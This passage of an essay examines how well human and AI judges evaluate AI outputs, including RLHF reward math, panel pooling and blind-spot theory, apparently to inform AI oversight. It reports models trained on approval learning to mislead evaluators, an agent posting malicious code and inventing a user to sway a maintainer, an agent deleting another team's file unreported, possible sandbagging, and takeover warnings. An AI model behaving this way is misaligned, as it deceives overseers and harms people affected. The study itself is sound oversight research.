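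When the AI was given only instructions, the trained readers clearly preferred the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI's. There is no objectively correct answer about which prose is better, so the experiment cannot prove that the trained readers were right. But they did at least share a standard, since their agreement on quality was 0.41, against 0.08 for the general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Unlike the general readers, they also gave lower marks to passages that Pangram, an automatic detector, rated as more likely to be AI-written.

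After fine-tuning, the trained readers switched to slightly preferring the AI's writing, and Pangram flagged only 3% of the AI passages, down from 97%. The fine-tuned passages may have been better. They may also have lost the quirks, such as clichés, that the trained readers had learned to dislike. Cliché density and similar measures of style explained only about 16% of the link between detectability and the trained readers' preferences, so clichés can't be the whole explanation. The gap between the trained and general readers narrowed because the writing changed, not because the general readers had learned anything.

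A panel of experts can be worth its cost with one model and add much less with the next, because the new model may no longer make the mistakes the experts know how to spot. A past test of the experts is therefore not enough to show that they will help with a new model.

### Why experience is not enough

Russell and colleagues gave their readers no training or feedback, but anyone who uses a chatbot every day has in effect seen thousands of examples labelled "AI", because they know where the text came from. They have also read plenty of human writing from before chatbots existed. The study therefore does not show that experience alone makes an expert. Daily use provides no such labels for quality, so a lawyer who reads AI summaries of contracts will not learn which ones left out an important clause unless somebody checks them against the contracts.

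Judges can learn which clues to trust only if they later find out the right answer. Without it, practice makes them faster and more comfortable with whatever rule they already use, including a bad one. Many experts seldom get the answer in their ordinary work. A fingerprint examiner does not know for certain who left a print at a crime scene, and a conviction is poor confirmation because the examiner's testimony may have contributed to it. Examiners can instead learn from prints of known origin, like those in the experiment.

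Tangen and colleagues found some evidence that years of service are a poor guide to which examiner is right. They simulated small groups of examiners and compared ways of choosing the group's answer. Following the most senior examiner helped less than following the most confident one, and both helped less than following the majority. But most of the examiners were very experienced, so this is weak evidence about how examiners with twenty years in the job compare with trainees.

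AI oversight has a worse version of the same problem. If a reviewer approves a subtly flawed piece of safety research, the flaw may not come to light for years, if ever. Meanwhile, the reviewer will have approved many more papers and may feel like an expert.

### What short training does

*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short course of labelled examples could teach people to recognise AI voices. Thirty native speakers of Mandarin heard 297 sentences and said whether a person or an AI had spoken each one. A third of the sentences were recordings of three real speakers, a third were clones from a model fine-tuned on those speakers, and a third were rougher clones made without fine-tuning. The listeners then heard about 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI" and took the test again with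 new sentences. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity during both tests.

| Type of speech to recognise | d′ before training | d′ after training |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Rougher clones | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuned clones | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Sensitivity rose a little for every type of speech, but the overall change fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The training may have helped slightly, but even a d′ of 0.54 means only about 61% correct answers for a listener with no bias towards either answer. The change in bias was much clearer. After training, listeners were much more likely to answer "AI", so counting only the clones they caught would overstate the benefit of training. Two thirds of the training recordings were AI, so the listeners may simply have learned to expect more of it.

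The brain recordings were more hopeful. Yang and colleagues estimated how closely brain activity followed changes in the speech's loudness. Before training, the responses to human and AI voices did not differ significantly. Afterwards, they differed at about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. The researchers conclude that the brain quickly adapts to acoustic differences that listeners have not yet learned to use, and that better training could teach people to use them.

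This is possible, but the evidence is weak. Two other analyses of the same recordings, including an attempt to work out from brain activity which kind of voice a listener was hearing, found nothing. The researchers report separate tests for the two sessions, which does not show that the difference grew between them. They also had no comparison group that took both tests without the training, so any change could have come from hearing the first 297 sentences. Even if a listener's brain responds differently to a clone, an overseer can't act on that until it changes the listener's answer.

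Another experiment found a similar gap between what listeners notice and what they report. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings that sounded artificial and to rate each voice on qualities such as how mechanical or expressive it sounded. The listeners marked fully synthetic speech less often than chance would predict, yet their ratings differed between real and synthetic voices. The marking task probably understates what they could hear, because it scored each 0.2-second segment separately. A listener who correctly suspected a clip but marked only its strangest moment would get most of it wrong. Still, asking reviewers to rate specific qualities may bring out information that a "real or fake?" question misses.

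Players of Müller and Choong's public listening game had to commit to an answer and were then corrected, whereas the 12 minutes of training with Mandarin voices only gave listeners labels. Players were right 67.0% of the time in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds were right 71.0% of the time. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Even this small gain may partly reflect better players being more likely to continue, since most people soon stopped playing (only 136 of the 1,768 reached round 50).

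Feedback therefore seems necessary for expertise but not sufficient. It can teach people to use differences they can perceive, but fakes from 138 different systems may have had no single difference to learn. Training may work better for pictures. *When fakes feel real*, a study of how younger and older adults respond to AI-generated faces, cites one experiment in which brief instruction helped people tell fake images from real ones, and another in which fuller training had lasting effects. For voices, nobody has ruled out that training longer than 12 minutes or 20 rounds would help more. The people who were best at recognising AI text had been using it regularly for their work.

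### When several judges are better than one

Combining the answers of several weak judges looks like a cheap alternative to finding a strong one. How well it works depends on how far their errors overlap. Suppose each judge forms an impression of how artificial a clip sounds, and each impression contains some random error. Averaging the impressions of n judges leaves the real difference between fakes and genuine clips as it was, but shrinks the error. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), the variance of the average error is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n times that of a single judge. Sensitivity is the real difference divided by the standard deviation of the error, so

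group d′ = d′ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For judges who each have a d′ of 0.2, which is barely better than guessing, this gives:

| Number of judges | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.63 | 0.37 |

A hundred independent judges with no bias toward either answer would together be right about 84% of the time. If their judgments had a correlation of only 0.1, they would be right about 62% of the time, and adding thousands more judges would hardly help. With a correlation of ρ, a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent judges, which is ten in this case. A panel of copies of one AI model might do even worse, since the copies would probably make many of the same mistakes.

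The formula covers only sensitivity. If all the judges lean towards the same answer, averaging their judgments reduces random variation but leaves the shared bias, so the group makes the same mistake more consistently.

This happened in the fingerprint experiment, where Tangen and colleagues took the majority vote of participants in groups of three. If each person says "same" with probability p, independently of the others, at least two out of three will say it with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is higher than p if p is above one half, and lower if p is below it. Voting therefore makes the more common answer even more common, whether or not it is right.

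| Pairs called "same", no time limit | One person | Three independent people (calculated) | Actual groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners, same finger | 85% | 94% | 96% |
| Examiners, different fingers | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Novices, same finger | 76% | 85% | 79% |
| Novices, different fingers | 60% | 65% | 71% |

(The paper gave the last figure as 79%, which Tangen, Kent and Searston (2023), in *Correction*, changed to 71%.)

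Pooling made the examiners almost perfect but made the novices more likely to declare a false match, because most novices were already inclined to say "same". Only three examiners and three novices judged any given pair without a time limit, so each figure in the last column is based on 24 pairs. The novices' results differ from the calculation by only one or two pairs.

The 20-second trials allowed much larger groups. With 35 novices voting, the share of true matches they recognised rose from 71% to about 90%, but they still called about half of the different-finger pairs "same". Most of the novices must have been fooled by the same resemblance on those pairs. Their d′ rose from 0.55 to roughly 1.3, but it would have reached about 3.3 if their errors had been independent. If the vote is treated as an average, the formula gives a correlation of around 0.16 between their errors. For the examiners,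 the benefit of larger groups levelled off at about nine people.

A group gains most from members who look for different things. Among Russell and colleagues' five experts, one noticed that AI articles kept quoting people called Emily or Sarah, another concentrated on whether quotations sounded natural, and another on how the article flowed. The five experts' majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles. It was right about all 60 in the final batch, even though one expert had missed every AI article in it. Five people who all relied on vocabulary would probably have done worse, however good each of them was alone.

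However, Tangen and colleagues point out that examiners whose judgments will be pooled may take less care if they expect colleagues to catch their mistakes. An organisation that tested its reviewers individually could then overestimate how well they would do as a panel.

### Voting or talking

Juries discuss the evidence, which could help members share what they have noticed or let the most forceful person win. In a 2024 study led by Agnes Bali, Basu and colleagues tested 23 groups of 5 to 12 Australians on 12 of the voice pairs from their earlier experiment. Each member first gave a private likelihood ratio. The group then talked by video call until everyone could accept one answer. Groups were not allowed to take an average or a simple majority vote.

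Five of the 23 groups scored better than the automatic system, which no individual listener had done in the earlier experiment. The system had a Cllr of 0.60, while the groups ranged from 0.38 (best) to 1.18 (worst), with a median of 0.68. The test was somewhat unfair to the system because the researchers chose pairs spread evenly over the range of its earlier answers, which included too many of its rare mistakes. On the full set of pairs, it had scored 0.42.

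The groups compared better with the system when only errors were counted. If answers of exactly 1 count as errors, 2 groups made fewer errors than the system, 8 made as many and 13 made more. If those answers are left out, 8 groups did better, 5 did the same and 10 did worse. Many of the groups could therefore tell the voices apart about as well as the system on these pairs, but they were worse at saying how strong the evidence was. Their ratios for same-speaker and different-speaker pairs were typically only about a sixth as far apart as the system's. The ranking by errors is rough because, with 12 pairs, one answer changes a group's error rate by about eight percentage points.

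The groups' agreed answers also scored better than the average of their members' private answers. This surprised the researchers, because Lorenz and colleagues had found that showing people one another's estimates made the average less accurate. Lorenz's participants saw the estimates without discussing them, which may explain the difference.

However, the comparison does not show that discussion helped anyone hear better. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the private ratios, which understates the evidence when judges are even partly independent. If ten people with independent errors each correctly report a ratio of 2, their combined evidence is 2^10, or 1,024, but the average is still 2. The averages were even more cautious than the agreed answers. An organisation could correct for this by calibrating the averages on cases with known answers, and might find them just as informative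 as the agreed answers, without a meeting of up to an hour and three quarters.

Compared with the system, every group still leaned towards "different speaker", both in its agreed answers and in its average. The typical agreed ratio was about 40% lower than the system's, much the same as for individuals. Multiplying every ratio by about 1.7 would bring the typical group into line with the system, but the members could not have discovered this through discussion, because nearly all of them leaned the same way.

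## What do AI systems learn from judges who cannot tell outputs apart?

A bias that judges share does more damage in training than on a jury. If correctness had little influence on the judges' choices, an AI system trained on those choices through RLHF learns whatever did influence them.

### From choices to rewards

The standard way to use preference labels relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, r, and assumes that a judge chooses answer A over answer B with probability

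P(A chosen) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%.

In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict judges' choices by estimating a score, r, for each answer. For each choice, training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), a penalty that is large when the rejected answer has the higher score. If one kind of answer wins a share p of its comparisons with another kind, the best-fitting gap in scores is ln(p/(1 − p)).

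When developers then train the AI system to score highly, they usually add a penalty, with weight β, for moving too far from the original system. In theory, perfect training would multiply the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Real training stops short of this, but the formula shows the direction and strength of its effect. The examples below take β to be 0.1.

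If judges choose at random and there are unlimited labels, every kind of answer wins half its comparisons, every gap is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and training favors no kind of answer. But with only 100 random labels comparing two styles of answer, there is more than a one in three chance that one style will win at least 55 times. A 55–45 split gives a gap of 0.20, which multiplies the odds of that style by e², or about 7. A system that used both styles equally often would end up using the lucky one 88% of the time. Training on random labels can therefore produce an arbitrary habit, even though the labels carry no information. Developers can catch this by testing the reward model on labels they held back, where it would be right only half the time.

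A reward model can pass that test by learning a bias the judges share. Suppose the judges can't see which answer is correct but choose the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model gives correctness a weight of 0 and scores long answers higher than short ones by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Training multiplies the odds of a long answer by about 58, so a system that wrote long answers half the time would write them 98% of the time. The reward model would predict held-back labels better than chance, and developers might conclude that it had learned something about quality.

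The problem can persist even when judges are slightly able to recognise correct answers. If they pick the correct answer over an equally long wrong one 55% of the time, correctness adds 0.20 to the score, while length still adds 0.41. A long wrong answer then outscores a short correct one, and training favours it by almost 8 to 1. A long correct answer would score higher still, but on a question the system cannot solve, training can raise the score only by making answers longer.

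This has happened with real labels. Singhal and colleagues, cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), trained a system using a reward model built from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The system learned to write long answers of lower quality.

### The price of a weak preference

Judges with little sensitivity can still provide useful labels, but developers need a lot of them. To detect that judges truly prefer one kind of answer a share p of the time, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent comparisons needed is about

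n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| Share choosing the better answer | Equivalent d′ | Gap in reward | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 47 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 190 |
| 55% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 780 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 19,600 |

(The second column assumes that judges see both answers side by side and have no bias towards either position.)

Halving the judges' edge over chance roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid experts about $31 an hour to rank research reports by AI systems, three at a time. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes and gave three comparisons, so each comparison cost about $8. At that price, detecting a 55% preference would cost about $6,400, and a 51% preference about $160,000. These figures are too low, because three comparisons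 from one ranking aren't independent.

The table also shows why biases tend to dominate. If judges favour longer answers 60% of the time and correct answers 51% of the time, detecting the preference for length takes about a hundredth as many comparisons as detecting the preference for correctness. A developer with a few thousand labels would have clear evidence that judges prefer longer answers but almost none that they prefer correct ones.

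### How often experts agree

When there is no answer key, researchers often measure how much judges agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 pairs of research reports written by AI systems. Before experts judged the reports, the researchers removed those with evident factual errors and kept the two best for each question. Three experts from a group of sixteen, all with at least a master's degree, then chose which report they preferred in each pair.

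Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, but some of that was chance, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that the kappa statistic corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Kappa here is (0.714 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.43. Experts agreed most about law and regulation (0.50) and least about the arts (0.35).

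Lv and colleagues describe 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. Their best model, which writes a separate list of criteria for each question, matched the experts' choice 65.7% of the time. GPT-5, asked directly which report was better, matched it 59.9% of the time. Using a fixed list of criteria written by people matched it 48.8% of the time, no better than chance.

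The upper bound may be too low, because 71.4% is how often two individual experts agree, while Lv and colleagues scored their models against the majority vote of three. If every pair were equally hard and the experts made independent mistakes, each expert would make the choice most experts favour on 83% of pairs, and a model that always made that choice would match the majority vote on 92%. If instead the experts all agreed on 43% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, no model could beat 71.4%. The real limit is probably between 71.4% and 92%. James also cites Richie and colleagues' warning against treating agreement between annotators as a hard ceiling for models. Lv and colleagues attribute most of their model's remaining errors to ambiguous pairs, but that follows only if the limit is close to 71.4%.

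Agreement also depends on how different the systems are. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed on 73.1% of comparisons between the best and worst of six systems, but on only 55.3% of comparisons between the best two. They agreed on 55.0% of comparisons across all six. These figures are not comparable with the 71.4%, because Hwang and colleagues allowed ties and counted it as a disagreement when one expert chose a tie and another chose a winner. The study also had only five experts. But the pattern is a problem for training, where the two answers often come from the same system and may differ even less than those of the best two systems did.

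Forcing a choice between similar answers may make labels worse. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, tried asking annotators which of two replies in a conversation was more reasonable. When both replies made sense, annotators struggled to rank them consistently, so the researchers switched to asking whether each reply was reasonable. Unless developers allow ties, a preference label cannot record that both replies are fine. A judge who sees no difference in quality must choose on some other basis, and if judges tend to use the same one, the reward model will learn that basis.

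### Training for approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes a system better or only more convincing. They used small language models and two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the reading task, with three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python judged the programming task, with ten minutes for each answer and the option to run the code. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

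| Task and source of the reward | Change in how often people approved answers | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general human preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, human judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more correct, but people approved far more of the wrong ones. In the second reading setup, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. Lack of effort does not explain the rise, since readers used all three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

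Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows how a model can learn to mislead the people judging it. In a pilot, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. After training, its wrong programs often passed every test people wrote for them. They were also harder to read, which made people rely on tests even more. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

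The reading results are weaker evidence than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The model in training received such a short extract that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. That model could hardly have learned to answer correctly, and the reward models could not have recognised a correct answer.

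Chandna and colleagues repeated the setup based on general preferences with a newer model, the full stories and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with people, so nobody knows how convincing these models' wrong answers were. They also found that cuts had affected about a third of the problems in the programming task, but they didn't retrain a model on it.

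Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, because human evaluators often work without it. Their paper did not mention this, and Chandna and colleagues are right that no sensible developer would train a model to answer questions about stories it had not received. But the experiments still help explain what happens when judges can't tell whether an answer is correct. A reward model with access to the story helped the model learn the right answers, while a reward that depended only on how an argument sounded taught it nothing about the story. It remains uncertain how much such training also teaches a model to mislead. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

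### Agents that pursue the score

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, and Geoffrey Hinton argue that RLHF rewards AI systems for scoring highly instead of teaching them to help people, and that systems are learning to game the grading (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano also said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In November 2026 he warned an audience in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defined a takeover as AI systems with goals being in charge and people being powerless to stop them (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

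Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project, then invented a user to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was acceptable. The maintainer was the judge, and the agent tried to change the verdict without changing the code. One incident can't show that training on approval caused this behavior, and the three-year forecast depends on many things besides training. But the incident does show that an agent may try to influence the judge as well as do the task.

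Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. Anyone who checked only the free space would have marked the task as a success.

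| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But Gray Swan designed the scenarios and knows what cheating looks like in them, while a judge reviewing ordinary work may not. A low figure is also only limited reassurance, because an agent may behave better when it recognises a test. The figures do not show where the cheating comes from. Developers train agents on both automatic tests and human preferences, and an agent can learn to exploit the gaps in both. Learning to cheat may also lead to worse behaviour. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later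 misbehaved in more serious ways.

### Can a student outgrow its judges?

A system can become more accurate than the judges who train it if their mistakes are random, but it can also learn mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose two supervisors mark sums as right or wrong, each with 70% accuracy. The first makes mistakes at random. The second is always wrong about sums with negative numbers, which make up 30% of the total, and always right about the rest. With enough marks from the first supervisor, a student can best predict them by working out which sums are right, so the student's accuracy can approach 100%. A student of the second supervisor can predict every mark by also learning the mistake about negative numbers, and would then be right only 70% of the time.

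If judges can recognise the better answer but 40% of their preference labels are wrong at random, the better answer still wins 60% of the time. The reward therefore still favours better answers, and developers need only collect more labels. As with pooling judges, averaging removes random errors but not shared ones. If judges share a bias towards longer answers, a reward trained on more labels will reflect that bias more clearly.

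Labels that experts disagree about can still be useful. Lv and colleagues trained an AI research system using their best model's criteria as the reward. The system scored 49.3 overall on a separate benchmark, compared with 41.8 without this training and 42.9 with a fixed list of criteria. However, AI models did the scoring, so some of the gain may come from reports that appeal to AI judges.

In 2023 Collin Burns and other researchers at OpenAI tested how far a student can surpass its supervisor, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on a task, used it to label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much of the gap the student had closed:

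gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy of a strong model trained on correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 80% and the strong model with correct labels 90%, the student has recovered two thirds of the gap. On standard language tasks, students regularly beat their supervisors. With the smallest supervisor, the largest student typically recovered about 25% of the gap, and nearly 80% when the researchers trained the student to favor its own confident answers over the supervisor's labels.

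But on the task closest to RLHF, predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. On several tasks, accuracy rose early in training and then fell as the student learned to copy the supervisor's errors. The supervisors were small models, and people's errors may be easier to copy, because a large language model has read an enormous amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting what people will wrongly believe.

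A student can beat its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved that, for a simplified problem of predicting numbers, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount by which the student fails to fit the supervisor's labels. A student that can reproduce all of its supervisor's mistakes therefore has no guaranteed advantage. A stronger student knows more about the task, but it can also learn more complicated mistakes.

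Using AI models as the judges does not remove the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reported that student models gained more from training on a supervisor model's labels when the two had different knowledge. It also found that different models' mistakes were becoming more alike as models improved. If a supervisor and student share a misconception, nothing the student has learned contradicts the supervisor's wrong label.

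Sometimes there is no single right answer that averaging judges' scores could recover. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business proposals and argue that many of their disagreements reflected real differences in professional judgement. A language model that had not been trained on the experts' scores matched one expert's score exactly 33.8% of the time and another's only 2.3%. Adding the experts' own descriptions of their criteria made one method of imitating them less accurate for seven of the nine, though the experts wrote these descriptions after scoring and may have been rationalising. Averaging such scores gives a compromise between different standards, which may not be what an overseer wants.

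Training can also turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains an invented statistic, and judges prefer such answers 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. A test of the judges on a thousand ordinary answers would include about one of these and would probably miss the problem. With β at 0.1, perfect training would multiply the odds of an invented statistic by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and 96% of answers would contain one. The judges would be as skilled as when they passed the test, but they would now mostly see the kind of answer that fools them.

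## What can a judge certify beyond its own perception?

Judges who approve invented statistics because they can't tell them from real ones won't catch the mistake by looking harder. Mahran's partition theory, published in October 2026, works out the consequences for any judge, human or machine. Most of its proofs are short, but the theory assumes much stricter conditions than real perception meets, and some of its conclusions depend on those conditions.

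### Classes, refinement and joins

The theory puts answers that look identical to a judge in the same class. If P(s) is what the judge perceives on seeing answer s, then s and t are in the same class when P(s) = P(t). Every answer the judge might see belongs to exactly one class, so the classes form a partition.

One partition refines another if each of its classes lies inside a class of the other. A proofreader who notices everything a colleague does, plus misplaced commas, has a partition that refines the colleague's. Often neither partition refines the other, as when a chemist and a statistician read the same paper and each catches things the other misses. The join of two partitions puts two answers in the same class only if both judges do, so it describes what the judges could tell apart if they shared everything they perceived.

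Mahran assumes that an answer affects a judge's behaviour only through what the judge perceives. This implies the first lemma, that a judge gives the same verdict on every answer in a class. The verdict on an answer s can be written as g(P(s)), where P(s) is what the judge perceives and g maps that perception to a verdict. If s and t are in the same class, then P(s) = P(t), so g(P(s)) = g(P(t)).

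This holds for grades, written explanations and confidence ratings. It also means that a longer rubric doesn't help if it only makes the judge look at the same things more carefully.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an AI assistant that was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant found three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge model that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it saw the passages too, it flagged the error. The same reply would have been correct if the passages had contained no prices, so a judge that saw only the reply could not have been right in both cases.

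Kumar and colleagues tested this on a larger set of answers with three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Each judge's score was the average of the share of faulty answers it flagged and the share of sound answers it passed, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 57 to 59% without the source material and 78 to 80% with it.

Feedback from a judge who lacks the relevant information can make an AI system's work worse. In one experiment, a system revised its answers after comments from a judge who had not seen the instructions, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the system to revise, without comments, raised the share to 87%. Hiding only the detailed requirements from the judge, a less extreme condition than hiding the whole task, did nearly as much damage.

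### What a pass shows

An AI system has a partition too, because it may be unable to tell some questions apart. If two questions look identical to the system but no reply is acceptable for both, then by the lemma it gives both the same reply and fails at least one. Passing on every question therefore certifies at least that the system can tell apart any two questions that have no acceptable reply in common.

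Passing a judge's test doesn't set an upper limit on what a system perceives, because the system can ignore distinctions that it perceives. Mahran imagines 20 worked solutions, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The judge reads only the final digit, so it sorts the solutions into ten classes, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. It sends the system a solution and accepts any reply with the same final digit. A system that reads the reasoning can pass by sending back the valid solution with that digit, but a system that reads only the digit can also pass. The judge can't tell these two systems apart, though it can catch one that misreads 8 as 3, because that system gives the same reply to solutions ending in 3 and in 8.

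Mahran proves that no other test this judge could grade would show more about what a system can tell apart. By the same reasoning, a capable system could deliberately perform like a weaker one, and a judge who saw only its replies might never know.

Even the minimum concerns discrimination, not competence. A program that copies its input would pass this test perfectly without knowing any arithmetic.

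Harder sums would not help this judge see the reasoning, since a valid and a flawed solution with the same final digit would still look identical. The judge would also have no warning that it was missing the reasoning, because its passes would look the same as those from a judge who checks it.

But harder questions can still be useful in practice. A flawed method might give the right digit on easy sums and the wrong one on hard sums, where the judge could catch it. The theory doesn't account for this benefit because it assumes that the judge has already asked every possible question. Harder questions can reveal differences that the judge is able to perceive, but they can't expand what the judge is able to perceive. In an open-ended research problem, the judge may have only the reasoning to check because there may be no final digit.

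Nobody can ask every question. If a system fails one question in a thousand, a random sample of 3,000 questions has about a 5% chance of including no failures (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So in practice a judge can certify even the minimum only with some probability, and only for the kinds of question in the sample.

A system can also pass by luck. Suppose it cannot tell two questions apart and answers at random, giving a reply that suits the first with probability p. Its chance of passing both is at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/4. If the judge asks each question five times, the chance of passing all ten is at most (1/4)⁵, about one in a thousand. Repetition therefore gives stronger evidence of the system's minimum ability, but it still does not reveal a maximum.

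### Why judges cannot find their own blind spots

The lemma also applies to what judges report about themselves. A judge that can't tell a sound proof from a flawed one will describe both in the same way and feel equally sure of both. Asking the judge to reflect on its possible weaknesses will therefore not reveal that it can't tell the two proofs apart.

A judge who can't tell two proofs apart when seeing them separately might be able to when seeing them together. Mahran points out that the result covers only things the judge sees separately, and that a pair seen side by side is a new thing to perceive. This is a good reason to show judges two answers at once, although some pairs will still look alike.

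A judge sometimes has to learn of a blind spot from somebody who can see the difference, and even then learns only that a difference exists. If a colleague insists that one of two identical-looking proofs is wrong, the judge can't confirm this by rereading them. Mahran describes a regress in which certifying a judge requires a sharper judge, who then needs certifying too. Overseers can stop the regress for practical purposes when a computer can check the answer or a bad prediction soon fails, but not when they have to judge whether an AI system would behave well in a situation nobody has yet seen.

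### When another judge is worth having

Suppose an AI system gives four answers to a question about a drug. One is fluent and correct, one fluent and wrong, one clumsy and correct, and one clumsy and wrong. An editor perceives only fluency, and a pharmacist perceives only correctness. The four answers form six pairs.

| Judges | Answers they cannot tell apart | Pairs they can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
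| Editor | The two fluent answers; the two clumsy answers | 4 |
| Pharmacist | The two correct answers; the two wrong answers | 4 |
| Editor and pharmacist | None | 6 |
| Editor, pharmacist and another editor | None | 6 |

Under Mahran's criterion, a new judge adds discrimination exactly when it tells apart some pair of outputs that the existing judges together do not. The pharmacist meets this criterion by telling apart every pair that the first editor could not, while the other editor fails it because she tells apart none of those pairs.

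An overseer also needs to know whether the new distinction matters. If the only aim is to reject wrong answers, the pharmacist is enough without either editor. Kumar and colleagues propose a standard under which a judge has seen enough when it can tell apart cases that deserve different verdicts.

The join also assumes that the judges share what they perceive, whereas a vote discards much of that information. Suppose the editors approve fluent answers and the pharmacist approves correct ones. With one editor, the two judges disagree about the fluent wrong answer and the clumsy correct one, so the overseer knows to look at those again. With two editors and a majority vote, the fluent wrong answer passes by two to one and the clumsy correct answer fails. The group can perceive as much as it could before the second editor joined, but its verdicts are now worse than the pharmacist's alone.

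Panels of AI models can go wrong in much the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this does not show that the panel collectively knew the answers, because at least one of 15 random guesses on a four-option question would be right 98.7% of the time.

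Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another and on similar tasks. The panel beat its best member on only one of three datasets, by 0.2 percentage points, and lost by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the others. On the first dataset, 9.1% of its unanimous verdicts were wrong. Better ways of weighting the votes, even with access to correct answers, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through shared errors. Using the best judge alone would often have been better, but an overseer needs some known answers to identify that judge.

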